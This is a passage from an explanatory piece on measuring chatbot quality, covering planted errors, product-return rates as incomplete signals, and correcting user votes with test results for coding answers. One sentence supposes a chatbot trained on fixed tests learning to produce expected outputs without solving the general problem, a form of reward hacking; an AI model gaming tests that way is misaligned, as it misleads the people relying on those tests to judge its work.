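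Checkable outcomes are also useful for testing other signals. Don-Yehiya and colleagues knew exactly what was wrong with the answers they had altered, which probably helps explain why people and the automated measure agreed much better on those answers than on real conversations. A company could plant errors in the same way to measure how often its users or automated judges notice them.

But outcomes such as returns can be incomplete too. Suppose buyers return 4% of $10 lamps and 4% of $200 lamps, and return only faulty ones. If they return 20% of the faulty cheap lamps and 80% of the faulty expensive ones, then 20% of the cheap lamps are faulty and only 5% of the expensive ones. In reality, people also return things for other reasons, such as finding a lower price, and returns take weeks to arrive.

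A test covers only what its author thought to check. A chatbot trained to pass a fixed set of tests might learn to produce the expected outputs without solving the general problem, which would be another case of reward hacking.

Companies can use outcomes to correct votes. The company behind a coding assistant could run tests on a random sample of answers and measure how often users vote on those that pass and those that fail. It could then use these response rates to correct the votes on its other coding answers. It could not assume that the same rates apply to birthday speeches, which can't be tested this way.
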